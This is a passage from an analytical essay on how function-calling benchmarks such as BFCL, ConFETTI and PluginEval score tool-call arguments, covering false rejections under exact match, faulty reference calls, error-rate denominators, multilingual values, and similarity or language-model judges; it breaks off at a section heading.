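If the accepted values cover only the forms that the benchmark's makers expected, rewording a request should lower the score even when the model understands it. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) tested this on 200 single-turn items from BFCL, using nine models that were near the top of the leaderboard in January 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all nine. Llama 3.1 70B reworded each request without changing its meaning. For example, a question about the depreciated value of "a property costing $200,000" became one about "a $200,000 asset". One of the two researchers read 50 of the reworded requests and found no change in meaning or in the values.

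A separate condition kept the original wording but gave the models more functions to choose from. The table converts the scores to percentages and gives the change in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Change | More functions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5 | 85.0 | −12.5 | 96.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 82.5 | −14.0 | 92.5 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5 | 83.5 | −13.0 | 95.0 | −1.5 |
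| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5 | 78.5 | −16.0 | 90.5 | −4.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 77.0 | −17.5 | 87.0 | −7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.5 | 76.5 | −16.0 | 87.0 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5 | 76.5 | −16.0 | 87.0 | −5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 84.5 | −7.0 | 89.0 | −2.5 |
| o1-mini | 90.5 | 77.0 | −13.5 | 88.5 | −2.0 |

Paraphrasing lowered scores by between 7.7% and 18.5% relative to each model's original score. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's reported percentages are within one percentage point of those calculated from their scores for every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report declines of 11% and 2% for Haiku, but its scores give declines of 17.3% and 5.9%. All three of its scores are also identical to GPT-4o mini's, so the Haiku row may contain a copying error and is best left out of any comparison.

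A weather request explains the most about these results. The original asks for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days, and the reference accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. The paraphrase changes the location to "Miami,FL". Models then give it as "Miami, FL", which is not an accepted value, so the checker marks them wrong. Accepting "FL" is probably an error in the other direction, because it lets a call for the whole state's humidity pass.

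When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor sorted the errors by type, 70% to 90% were mismatches in argument values. They conclude that most of the failures come from the evaluation method, which rejected correct answers, rather than from the models' sensitivity to paraphrasing. The Miami case makes this plausible, but the 70% to 90% also includes any values that were wrong. BFCL's checker would report the same type of error for "Miami, FL" and for "Tampa", so the figure is better read as an upper limit on the share of errors where a correct value was rejected than as an estimate of that share.

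Some of the 90-odd percent scored on the original requests comes from copying. A model that copies a place name from the request will usually match the reference, because the person who wrote the accepted values was looking at the same request.

Some models lost more than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was eighth of the nine on the original items and second on the paraphrases, half a point (one item in 200) behind Qwen2.5-72B. A benchmark that rejects some correct spellings can thus change the models' ranking as well as lower all their scores. We can't tell from these numbers how much of Sonnet's advantage comes from better reading and how much from writing place names in a form that happened to be on the list.

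Newer models have the same problem. In *Lost in Execution*, Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on items from BFCL's fourth version. GPT-5 paraphrased the requests or replaced single words with synonyms, and people reviewed the results. In English, both changes caused substantially more failures, which Luo and colleagues attribute to values that no longer matched the expected text. Better models may not help much here, because even a very capable model has no access to the list of accepted values and cannot determine which of several good spellings are on it.

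The condition with more functions is a useful contrast because it kept the wording of the requests unchanged. For each request, Llama 3.1 70B wrote related but different requests, and CodeLlama-13B wrote functions that would serve them. A similarity filter removed any new function that did the same thing as the original. The remaining additions raised the average number of functions per item from 2.7 to 5.6. Scores fell by 1.0 to 7.5 points, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor treat these losses as the models' own failures. Models chose the wrong function, made two calls where one was enough, or gave the right function wrong arguments.

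In one example, a user asks where Manchester United ranks in the Premier League. The correct call is `sports_ranking("Manchester United", "premier league")`, but a model calls `football_league.ranking("premier league")` and gets the full table. The two calls return different information, so they are not equivalent, but the table includes the club's position and the agent could still answer the user. This is a milder failure than selling stock instead of buying it.

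On average, paraphrasing lowered the nine models' scores by 13.9 points, and the extra functions lowered them by 3.7. The drop from paraphrasing includes many correct calls counted as errors, but the drop from the extra functions comes mostly from real mistakes. A developer might therefore do better to work on the choice of functions first, even though the wording of requests had the larger effect on scores.

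### Faulty reference calls

Longer lists of accepted values don't help if the reference call itself is wrong. *CONFETTI* (2025) turns 109 conversations into 506 test items, one for each turn in which the agent should call a function. The model sees the conversation up to that point, including earlier calls and their results. While checking early results, Agarwal and colleagues noticed reference calls that did not fit the conversations. They then reviewed the whole set and corrected 71 references (14%).

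In the largest group, with 21 cases, the reference has the right function but a wrong value. For example, a user asks for the balance of a savings account, but the reference contains the checking account's number. Another 14 references call the wrong function. In one of these, a user wants to know what an insurance policy covers, and the reference calls `get_policy`, which returns general information, instead of `get_available_coverage`, which answers the question. Seven references contain the wrong text, such as the subject "Secret Santa RSVP" for an email about a "white elephant RSVP". The remaining faults include a 4:20 PM Eastern time appointment booked for 09:20 universal time instead of 20:20, and a timestamp with the impossible hour of 24.

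When the annotator's reference call is wrong, exact-match scoring gives 0 to a model that answers correctly and 1 to a model that makes the same mistake as the annotator.

The team also changed the user's side of the conversation in 86 items. In 85 of them, the user mentions a date without a year, but the reference includes a specific year. When a user wants to "fly on the 25th of December", the reference date is 2023-12-25. Nothing in the conversation indicates 2023, and a model running in 2026 has good reason to choose another year or to ask. The team added the year to the user's message and left the reference unchanged. In the remaining item, the reference assumed that the user was in California, so the team added that to the message. Since 19 items needed both kinds of repair, the changes affect 138 items in total, or 27% of the benchmark.

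*Tokengeist* (2026), which traces details in an agent's answers back to earlier turns of the conversation, describes the same problem and also reports 86 affected turns. Because the counts are identical, it may well be using the same set of corrections, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

The review probably missed some errors. GPT-5 read every item and flagged the references it judged to be wrong, and a human reviewer then accepted, declined or edited each suggestion. No person checked the items it did not flag, so an annotator's mistake would have stayed in if GPT-5 made the same one. The results give no sign that the corrections favor OpenAI's models, which make up six of the eight that Agarwal and colleagues compare. On the 52 ConFETTI items in their test set, the best single model was Qwen-3.5-9B, with 48.1%. About a third of those items were still scored wrong for all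 eight models after the cleaning.

Experts have also disputed verdicts from benchmarks other than ConFETTI. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts read the complete records of 496 tasks from four benchmarks, which took about 11 minutes per task. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%), including 40 of the 200 from BFCL's fourth version. The BFCL result is hard to apply to single calls because the sample includes multi-turn tasks, which BFCL scores by the final state, and because the paper does not split the 40 disagreements into false rejections and false acceptances.

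Of the 11 disagreements reported in 112 tasks from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, eight were false rejections and three were false acceptances. One false rejection came from a simple error in the expected answer. A user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. The test requires the text "1628" in the reply, a total that includes the flights the user has just asked to cancel. The agent failed the task even though it made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state.

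Vaghasiya and colleagues have an incentive to find such errors, since their paper also presents their own benchmark as an improvement. Readers can easily verify the flight example from the paper's numbers, but the 18.5% depends on their experts' judgment.

In a smaller audit, by contrast, annotators judged almost all the mismatched values to be wrong. Ma and colleagues needed examples of wrong arguments for their study, so they collected cases from ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in which tools return long results. In each case, one of 30 models had called the right function with a value that differed from the reference. Two annotators checked a random sample of 100 of these values. They confirmed 97 as wrong, judged that two could also be correct, and could not decide about one.

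In that sample, only 2% of the mismatches were clearly false rejections. With 100 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, still well below the 18% of rejected BFCL answers that Agarwal and colleagues would accept. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first counts arguments judged by human readers and the second counts whole answers judged by a checker.

The type of argument probably explains much of the difference. In one task that Ma and colleagues describe, the agent has to look up a rental car by its ID, 657356933, copied from an earlier search result. Any deviation from that number is an error, whereas a place name in an ordinary question can take five or six reasonable forms. Ma and colleagues did not audit the labels they took from BFCL's checker, so their result does not establish how often that checker is wrong about values.

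### Tools that accept only one form

The main defense of strict matching is that real tools can be strict too. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method penalizes harmless variation, but argue that it reflects whether a call would run without help from the surrounding system. In an example from *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), a tool that expects a database field called `employee_counts` may fail if the model asks for `employees`. The same call could succeed if the tool's developers had added a search for the closest field name, so whether the two names are equivalent depends on the tool's design.

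The tool's documentation often determines whether an argument is correct. In an example from Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a user wants a flight to Tokyo "departing June 1, 2026", and the schema declares the departure date as a string in "date" format, which in JSON Schema means 2026-06-01. A model that copies the user's wording has made a mistake, even though a person would understand it.

Models do sometimes break formatting rules stated in a parameter's description. Skripko (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, added a rule to the description of one parameter in each function, such as a ban on punctuation or a required number of words. A program then checked whether the model's value obeyed the rule, without using a reference call. None of the models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored above 80% on the 750 cases. Opus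 4.1 followed rules about word count 94% of the time but rules about the number of words in capitals only 20% of the time. Many of the rules are artificial, and Skripko dropped the ones that models found easy, so the results don't measure how often a model gets an ordinary date format wrong. The models are also more than a year old.

BFCL's string comparison would miss many violations of documented formats because it deletes common punctuation marks and ignores capital letters. It would accept "20260601" as the date of the Tokyo flight, or a value with commas where the description forbids them. A checker can thus be too strict about "Miami, FL" and too lenient about a documented format, so making it uniformly stricter or more lenient would fix one error and worsen the other.

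The correct language for an argument also depends on the tool. Luo and colleagues translated BFCL requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo but left the functions and reference calls in English. Models often chose the right function but copied values from the request in the user's language. These were counted as errors, although most had the right meaning. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) deals with the opposite problem. A Spanish speaker orders food, the model fills in the order in English, and the ordering system fails because it needs the values in Spanish. The paper measures argument language separately from function choice and argument completeness, so that a wrong language is not mistaken for a misunderstanding.

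Both studies treat the mismatch as a real failure, and both may be right about their own tools. But Luo and colleagues used BFCL's method of comparison, which does not run the calls. Their test stipulates that the tools accept only English, so it assumes that a Chinese city name would fail. That assumption is reasonable for an internal code such as a product category, but a commercial weather service might well recognize the Chinese name.

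Whether an unusual form should count as an error depends on whether the tool would accept it and whether the model could have known. If the schema prescribes a format, a model that ignores it should score 0. If the schema describes the location only as a string and the tool rejects "Miami, FL", the call fails in practice, but a developer would do better to rewrite the description than to look for another model. If nobody has built the tool, as can happen in a benchmark that never runs its functions, only the schema determines what the tool accepts. The benchmark's makers then have to list every sensible form or find another way to compare values. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest measuring similarity in meaning or using a language model as judge, but both methods can make errors too.

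The schema could also specify the required form. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes an optional field for example inputs to a tool. Including "Miami, Florida" as an example in the schema would show the model which form to use, and it would be much more reasonable to mark "Miami, FL" as an error.

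## What the score shows about argument accuracy

An exact-match score of 0 does not show what is wrong with a call, even when the reference is correct and the accepted values are complete. The table shows six kinds of argument error in the stock order from BFCL, where the correct call has `order_type="Buy"`, `price=457.23` and `amount=150`.

| Error | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing argument | No `amount` | The tool returns an error |
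| Invented argument | An extra `currency="USD"` | The tool returns an error or ignores the extra field |
| Misnamed argument | `quantity=150` | The tool returns an error |
| Wrong type | `amount="150"` | The tool returns an error, unless it converts text to numbers |
| Wrong value | `order_type="Sell"` | The tool sells the stock |
| Right value in the wrong form | `order_type="Purchase"` | The order goes through if the tool recognizes the synonym |

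The first four usually produce an error message, and an agent that reads it can try again with one more call. "Sell" produces no error because it is a valid value, but for a different request. Exact match scores all six calls 0, and it also gives 0 to a calendar entry with "15 June" where the reference has "15th June".

Voice assistants are prone to silent errors. *BFCL Audio*, a set of about 6,200 spoken tasks, gives the example of an assistant hearing "Austin" as "Boston" and booking the wrong flight. Noise made every system noticeably worse, and even the best one dropped by about 10%.

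Lists of error types rarely account for harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, describes seven types of error from the ToolScan benchmark, three of which concern arguments: wrong values, wrong names and wrong types. A strict checker would classify both "Sell" and "15 June" as wrong values. Luo and colleagues rank errors by how much they interfere with running the call. Malformed output is the most severe, a missing parameter comes next, and a wrong value is near the bottom. On that scale, "Sell" is a milder error than a missing `amount`, although only "Sell" would cost the user money. Ranking errors by harm would require information about which actions are hard to undo, and schemas seldom include that.

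### Wrong names and wrong values

Researchers who scored the parts of a call separately have found different weak points. *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested models of that year as mobile phone assistants. In the user logs the researchers studied, 76% of requests were shorter than ten tokens (words or pieces of words), so an assistant often has to ask for details. They had each model write a provisional call at every turn of the conversation and measured three kinds of error: parameter names that did not belong in the call, missing parameters, and wrong values.

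At the first turn, when details were still missing, the rate of wrong names was 8.5% for GPT-4o and 52.5% for the much smaller Ministral 8B. By the last turn, the rates had fallen to 6.6% and 18.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that incomplete information leads models to invent parameters. Scoring only the last call would miss much of this, because by then the user has supplied the details. For GPT-4o, missing parameters (8.8%) and wrong values (8.4%) were more common than wrong names at the last turn. Some wrong values were out of date rather than invented, as when a user changes a date from June 1 to July 8 but the model keeps June 1.

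*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) reports that wrong values were by far the largest problem with arguments. The paper's program, developed at Apple, writes test scenarios for a set of tools using only the tools' schemas. A language model then judged the calls in 391 records. It gave full marks for the decision to use a tool in 98% of records and for the choice of tool in 77%, but for the arguments in only 42%. The arguments were partly right in nearly all the other records. Wrong values affected 223 records and wrong names only 11.

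The counts for the six kinds of argument fault add up to 360, but only about 227 records had imperfect arguments. Some records must therefore be counted more than once, possibly because the judge's instructions required a wrong value to lose the marks for type, format and relevance as well. The ranking of the faults by frequency is therefore more reliable than their shares of the total. A second judge, from another company, also found wrong values to be the most common fault.

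These results describe tool calls that a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote as expected answers, not calls made by an agent under test. The model wrote each scenario's calls before the program generated any tool results, so it had to make up values that a real agent would have copied from an earlier result. These are in effect draft reference calls, and if a benchmark used them without review, exact match would penalize agents that didn't repeat the model's mistakes.

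Two of the examples show why values are harder than names. The `set` command of Redis, a data store, has an optional expiry time, which the model often omitted when the scenario called for temporary data. The schema permits this, so only someone who understood the scenario could tell that an argument was missing. Seven of the tools for Git, a program that tracks versions of files, have a parameter called `ref`, which can mean the commit to start from, the version to compare against or the object to show. A model can therefore get the name right every time and still misunderstand what the parameter is for.

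### PluginEval

*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of real agents, separates argument errors from errors in choosing tools. The released dataset has 3,000 requests in Chinese, covering 54 plugins with 63 tools in nine domains. Of the requests, 2,500 are "positive" and need at least one call. The other 500 are "negative" requests that look as if they need a tool but should not get one, for instance because they ask for something slightly beyond what the plugin can do.

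Several language models each proposed a complete reference call. A program checked each proposal against the schema, and another model judged whether the arguments followed from the request. The program then ran the call on the real tool, and a further check tested whether the result answered the request. If no proposal scored high enough, the models tried again with a record of what had failed. When Xu and colleagues removed the checks on content, the false-positive rate rose from 0% to 78%, because many calls that fit the schema and ran without errors returned irrelevant results. Three people reviewed a sample of 300 finished items, and each judged 96% to 97% of them valid.

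PluginEval scores arguments with GPT-5.2 rather than exact match. The model compares each call with the reference and accepts aliases, different formats and equivalent numbers. Human reviewers confirmed 88% to 93% of a sample of the argument errors it reported. The argument error rates therefore exclude most harmless differences of form. The table gives percentages of positive requests, except for the last column, which gives the percentage of negative requests that led to a spurious call.

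| Model | All correct | Missed a tool | Time error | Missing argument | Other wrong value | Spurious call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0 | 17.7 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9 | 18.3 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.8 | 24.3 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 33.7 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 33.2 |

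Every model made argument errors in 17% to 21% of positive requests. Correct calls in an unexpected form can explain only a small part of this, so the false rejections in BFCL don't mean that models have mastered arguments. Stronger models have appeared since this test and may make fewer errors.

Time expressions were the largest class of argument error for all five models, making up about half of each model's total. This is plausible, since a model given a phrase such as "next weekend" must work out today's date, the right days, and whether the tool takes one date or a range. But the scoring rule may also have raised the count, because Xu and colleagues told the judge to be strict about time and never treat a date range as equivalent to a single date, while allowing more variation elsewhere.

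Among the other errors, GPT-5.4 left out arguments more often than it gave wrong values, while Claude Opus 4.6 did the reverse. A developer could catch some of GPT-5.4's omissions by checking for required fields before running a call, but that check wouldn't catch Claude's wrong values.

### The choice of denominator

GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate of argument errors in PluginEval, at 17.08% of positive requests, but it also completed the fewest requests correctly. It completed so few mainly because it missed a required tool in 33.72% of positive requests, which also left fewer calls in which it could make argument errors.

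In numbers, GPT-5.4 missed a tool in 843 of the 2,500 positive requests. It found the required tools in the other 1,657 and made an argument error in 427 of those, or 25.8%. If $M$ is the share of requests with a missed tool and $E$ the share with an argument error, the error rate among requests where the model found the tools is

$$E_{\text{found}} = \frac{E}{1 - M}.$$

The next table applies this formula to all five models. Xu and colleagues also report results for an easier mix of requests, with 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard instead of 40%, 40% and 20%. A positive request is easy if the model can take the answer directly from it, medium if it requires one step of inference, and hard if it requires more than one.

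| Model | Original mix: all positive requests | Original mix: tools found | Easier mix: all positive requests | Easier mix: tools found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.4% | 21.1% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.5% | 21.4% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.8% | 23.0% | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.9% | 27.6% | 12.1% | 14.4% |

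On the original mix, GPT-5.4 falls from first place to fourth when we count only requests where the model found the tools. On the easier mix, it is nearly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by the same measure. So GPT-5.4 seems to struggle with arguments mostly when requests need some inference.

This measure is also biased, because each model is scored on a different set of requests. If GPT-5.4 mostly missed tools on hard requests, its remaining requests are easier than Claude's, and it would look even worse in a fair comparison. It would be best to compare arguments only on requests where all five models found the tools, but this can't be done from the published totals.

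BFCL's own strict checker can also make one model's arguments look more accurate than another's when they are not. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares three versions of a model, fine-tuned on ToolAce, APIGen and the paper's own data, on 200 BFCL items that need several calls to several functions. The ToolAce version made the right number of calls but got a name or value wrong on 7% of items, against 10% for each of the other two. But it made the wrong number of calls on 36% of items and produced unreadable output on another 2%. Among items with the right number of calls, the error rates are 11.3% for ToolAce, 10.7% for APIGen and 11.1% for the paper's own data. With so few items, these differences are too small to separate the three versions.

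A longer list of tools has a similar effect. Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *RGFC*, gave six small models the same requests with between 5 and 3,000 functions to choose from. Their checker first tests whether the function is on the list, then whether the call has the right fields, and finally whether the request supports each value. On items from BFCL, the share of calls passing all three tests fell from 63% with short lists to 9% with long ones. More calls failed an earlier test, so fewer reached the test of argument values. Counting only value errors could therefore make a long list of tools appear to improve a model's arguments.

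*MultiCAT-Bench*, a set of 3,789 test cases, reports separate scores for tools and arguments. Averaged over ten models, recall was about 81% for tool names, 90% for arguments and 72% overall. The overall figure is close to 81% of 90%, or about 73%, so the argument figure probably covers only calls where the model found the right tool. If so, the models lost about twice as much recall by missing tools as by getting arguments wrong.

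The right denominator depends on what the reader wants to know. A user cares most about the share of all requests that are completely correct, and on that measure Claude Opus 4.6 is 18 points ahead of GPT-5.4. A developer who wants to improve how a model fills in arguments needs that share among only the requests where the model found the tools, which an exact-match score does not provide.

### Format rules in parameter descriptions

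Skripko's test of formatting rules isolates formatting errors in argument values. He used GPT-5 to write user requests based on the original functions, which lacked these rules, so the requests never supply a value in the required format. The model being tested has to read the rule in the parameter's description and convert the value.

Scores varied widely across the 15 types of rule, each tested with about 50 cases. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, wrote a valid Python list in 98% of cases but valid JSON, a common data format, in only 58%. The older o4-mini got 84% of the lists right but none of the JSON, which suggests that it misread the JSON rule in the same way every time. That might be easier to fix than occasional errors. Extra reasoning time raised Claude Opus 4.1's score on rules about the number of commas from 52% to 78%, but left its JSON score at 68%.

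JSON and Python lists are more realistic requirements than counting commas, since many tools need them. A high overall score would be of little use to a developer whose model fails on the one format their tool requires.

Skripko's program checks only form, so a well-formed JSON string with the wrong city would pass. A benchmark could run this test alongside BFCL's comparison of content and record the two results separately. Then "20260601" in a field that requires "2026-06-01" would count as the right date in the wrong form.

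Claude models often asked the user for clarification when they were unsure about a detail, so Skripko added an instruction to always call a function and never ask. This made the models easier to compare, but an agent that asks before sending an uncertain value may be more useful in practice.

### Requests in other languages

A value's language is also part of its form, and it can account for a large share of the errors when users don't write in English. In Luo and colleagues' translated versions of BFCL, where the functions accept only English values, the most common new error was a value in the user's language. To measure how much of the loss came from misunderstanding, they also tested partly translated requests that kept the words needed for the arguments in English.

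Leaving the values in English greatly reduced the number of errors. GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B made fewer errors than on fully translated requests, and in some cases did as well as on the English originals or better. Models can evidently understand a Chinese or Hindi request well enough to find the right function and information. But the English values also give the model the expected wording to copy, so the partly translated test is easier in more than one way.

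Given requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language with little training data, the models rarely copied Igbo words into the arguments but more often misunderstood the request. An overall accuracy figure would not show that Chinese users mostly need a translation step, while Igbo users need a model that knows their language better.

Luo and colleagues tried three remedies: telling the model to write values in English, translating the request beforehand, and translating the values afterwards. All three reduced language errors in Chinese and Hindi, but none brought scores back to the English level. Translating the request generally worked better than translating the values, because the translator had the whole request as context. For Igbo, the remedies helped little and sometimes made results worse.

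Exact match causes some of the remaining loss. Translation often replaces the original word with a synonym, which the checker rejects. The test also includes requests that no model could be expected to match. "Queen-size bed" has no close equivalent in many languages, so the reviewers accepted translations that mean "a large bed". A model that asks for a large bed scores 0 because the reference still contains the original term. The results therefore understate how well the remedies work, although it is unclear by how much.

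*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* assumes the opposite, that values should be in the user's language unless the tool's documentation specifies another. On Spanish requests, its 14-billion-parameter starting model chose the right tool and supplied all the required argument names in 91% of turns, but it wrote the values in Spanish in 52% and got the complete call right in 32%. The researchers selected these turns, about 16% of their dataset, partly because a model had made language errors on them, so such errors are much less common in ordinary use. After fine-tuning on Spanish examples, the model wrote the values in the right language in 79% of turns and got the complete call right in 67%.

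In one of the paper's examples, a user asks in Spanish to book a flight to Paris for tomorrow. The paper marks "París" and "mañana" as right, and "Paris" and "tomorrow" as wrong. Luo and colleagues' rule would reverse these verdicts. An actual booking system would probably require an airport code and a numeric date and reject both versions.

The language of the tool descriptions can also matter. In *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, agents completed 68% of tasks when all tool descriptions were in English, but 55% when some were in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese. Most of the drop came with the first added language.

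### Guessed values that match

A matching value does not prove that the model worked it out. Suppose a model determines an argument correctly from the conversation in a share $q$ of cases and guesses in the rest, and a guess matches the reference with probability $g$. The share of matching values is then

$$m = q + (1 - q)\,g.$$

Exact match gives a correct argument the same credit however easy it is to guess. A random guess at a yes-or-no argument is right half the time ($g = 0.5$), so a score of 95% means that the model worked out the value in only 90% of cases. For the nine-digit rental-car ID in the study by Ma and colleagues, $g$ is practically zero, so a match is very strong evidence that the model found the number.

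Default values can make the problem worse. If 80% of the users in a test of NVIDIA's weather function want Celsius, its default unit, a model that always omits the unit scores 80% on that argument even if it ignores which unit users request. Adding a few more requests for Fahrenheit to the test would reveal this.

Guessing can even be the only way to score, as with the uncorrected ConFETTI dates. A model that guessed 2023 could get 1, while one that asked which year the user meant would get 0.

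To tell a guess from a justified value, a scorer has to trace the value to its source. Ma and colleagues distinguish five possibilities: the value is in the part of the conversation shown to the judge, only in an earlier part or an earlier tool result, in the conversation but in another format, in the schema as a default, or in none of these places. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, uses similar criteria to decide whether an agent made up an argument. It accepts values from the user or an earlier result, standard defaults, the results of simple arithmetic, and reasonable inferences from what the user wants. For example, a total that the agent gets by adding three prices is not made up, even if it appears nowhere in the conversation.

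A value that has a source can still be wrong, even if it was copied from the user's own words. In Ma and colleagues' single-turn sample, 77% of default values were correct, compared with 75% of values that appeared in the conversation. In one of their multi-step samples, 83% of values found only in the full history were correct, compared with 82% of those in view. These samples deliberately mix correct and wrong calls, so the percentages do not measure models' general accuracy.

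Garimella and colleagues' third test, which checks values against the request without using a reference call, has the same limitation. If a user wants to fly from Austin to Boston and the model swaps the two cities, the call still passes because both values are in the request. When the six small models could retry up to 14 times, with no feedback except that the last attempt had failed, the average share of calls that passed all three tests rose from 44% to 59%. Agreement with the reference calls, measured by F1, rose only from 51% to 54%, so many of the repaired calls were evidently still wrong.

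The test can also reject correct values because it looks for matching words and numbers. Taken literally, it would reject `p=0.6` in the die question, where the user gives the probability as 60%. Tracing values to see whether the model had grounds for them is therefore most useful alongside a comparison with the reference, which tests whether they are right.

In multi-step tasks, a program can do part of the tracing. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) uses an artificial environment that logs every call, argument and result, so it can detect when a model uses a value that neither the request nor an earlier call has established. Using such a value was the most frequent type of failure. In 18% to 33% of each model's failures, the model used a wrong value when it could have looked up the correct one in the log.

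In the stock order, a model that has seen this BFCL item in training could write `price=457.23` without calling `get_stock_info`. Comparing only the final order would give it a score of 1, but the log would show that it never looked up the price. A benchmark could also change the price in the simulated market and run the task again. A model that remembers the answer would still offer 457.23 instead of looking up the new price.

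## Judging a call by its meaning or by its result

A checker that compares text with a list of accepted values rejects "Miami, FL" if the list contains only "Miami". Researchers have tried to avoid such errors by measuring how similar two values are, asking a language model whether two calls mean the same thing, and running both calls and comparing what they return. All three methods accept some correct calls that exact match rejects, but they also accept some wrong calls that exact match would have rejected. The number of wrong calls they accept depends heavily on the type of argument.

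### Text similarity

A similarity test turns two pieces of text into one number and accepts the pair if the number reaches a threshold. Agarwal and colleagues set theirs at 0.85 and Liang and colleagues at 0.7, but the two numbers are not on the same scale. The first applies to the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the second to ROUGE-L, which only counts shared words. If two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, and the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order has length $L$, then

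$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

In an example from *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, "The weather is cold today" and "It is freezing today" share only "is" and "today", so they score 4/9, or 0.44. A threshold of 0.7 rejects this pair, although the sentences mean nearly the same thing.

Swapping the two account numbers in the instruction "Transfer 500 dollars from 48210 to 48219 for the March rent" sends the money in the opposite direction. The swapped version still passes with a score of 0.82, because nine of the eleven words appear in the same order.

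Embeddings have a similar weakness. Training gives similar vectors to texts that occur in similar contexts, which works well for "cold" and "freezing". But account numbers all occur in the same contexts, and a model breaks 48210 and 48219 into mostly the same pieces. Their vectors are therefore likely to be close, even though to a bank these two accounts have no more in common than any other two.

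Agarwal and colleagues apply the similarity test only to references that contain a space. This avoids the simplest version of this problem, since a bare account number has to match exactly. But a phone number written as groups of digits separated by spaces would still go on to the similarity test.

Liang and colleagues also try an exact comparison first, after converting dates to one format, parsing lists written as text, and removing punctuation and articles. They also remove digits from tool names, which would make `search_v1` and `search_v2` the same tool. On single-turn requests, adding the similarity test raises the argument accuracy of their fine-tuned model from 31.6% to 52.4%, so about two fifths of the credit comes from calls that match only approximately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rises from 30.3% to 47.9%. The test affects the ranking of the eight models less than their scores, since only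 the bottom two swap places. The scores don't measure how many of the approximate matches were correct.

The ROUGE-L score also depends on how much text is compared. The stock order written as one string has eight words, counting the four parameter names and their values. Changing "Buy" to "Sell" leaves seven of the eight unchanged, which gives a score of 0.875 and a pass. Comparing only "Buy" with "Sell" gives 0.

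A similarity threshold that works for one model and one kind of text can fail for another. For *RealICU* (2026), a benchmark of medical decisions in intensive care, a specialist labelled 100 pairs of recommended actions, half of which matched. With a threshold of 0.5, an embedding model trained on medical text accepted 92% of the matching pairs and none of the others. At 0.7 it still accepted none of the others, but only 32% of the matching pairs. Anyone who uses embeddings to compare tool arguments needs to calibrate the threshold in a similar way. The non-matching pairs should include near misses, such as two messages that differ only in an amount, because unrelated pairs are easy to tell apart.

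### Language models as judges

A judge receives the two calls, usually with the user's request and the tool's schema, and returns a verdict. *FunctionChat-Bench* (2024), a test of tool use in Korean conversations, gave its judge the expected answer and a list of acceptable arguments. It used a judge partly because existing checkers could not recognize the same value in another language.

A judge is most useful for free text. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) includes a tool that operates a computer from a written instruction. The instruction in the expected call is to "enter" a new patient record, while the instruction in the agent's call is to "add" one. The judge's instructions treat these as equivalent, and nobody could list every acceptable wording in advance.

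The same leniency can let serious errors pass in other arguments. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a test of voice agents, instructs its judge to accept "Vegas" for "Las Vegas" and any number within 5% of the expected one. An order for 157 shares would therefore pass when the user asked for 150, at an extra cost of about $3,200 in the BFCL example. If an argument should come from an earlier result, such as a flight's ID, the judge accepts any real value that could plausibly have come from there, so it would accept the ID of the wrong flight.

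*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* includes a more careful prompt. The judge sees the request, the schema, the reference call and the model's call. It must reason about whether the tool names are the same, the values mean the same thing, and the user would get the same result. The prompt gives "NYC" and "New York" as an example of equivalent values.

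Whether a real tool would agree depends on how it looks up places:

- A weather service that searches a database of place names would probably find the same city for both.
- A company database that stores "New York" and compares strings literally would return nothing for "NYC".
- A flight search that requires codes might accept only "NYC", which airlines use for the city's airports as a group.
- A tax function with separate fields for city and state would need "New York" as the state, where "NYC" is simply wrong.

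If the schema describes the format, the judge may be able to tell from it whether the tool accepts "NYC" for "New York". Otherwise the judge has to guess how the tool behaves, even though it knows that both names mean the same city.

### How reliable judges are

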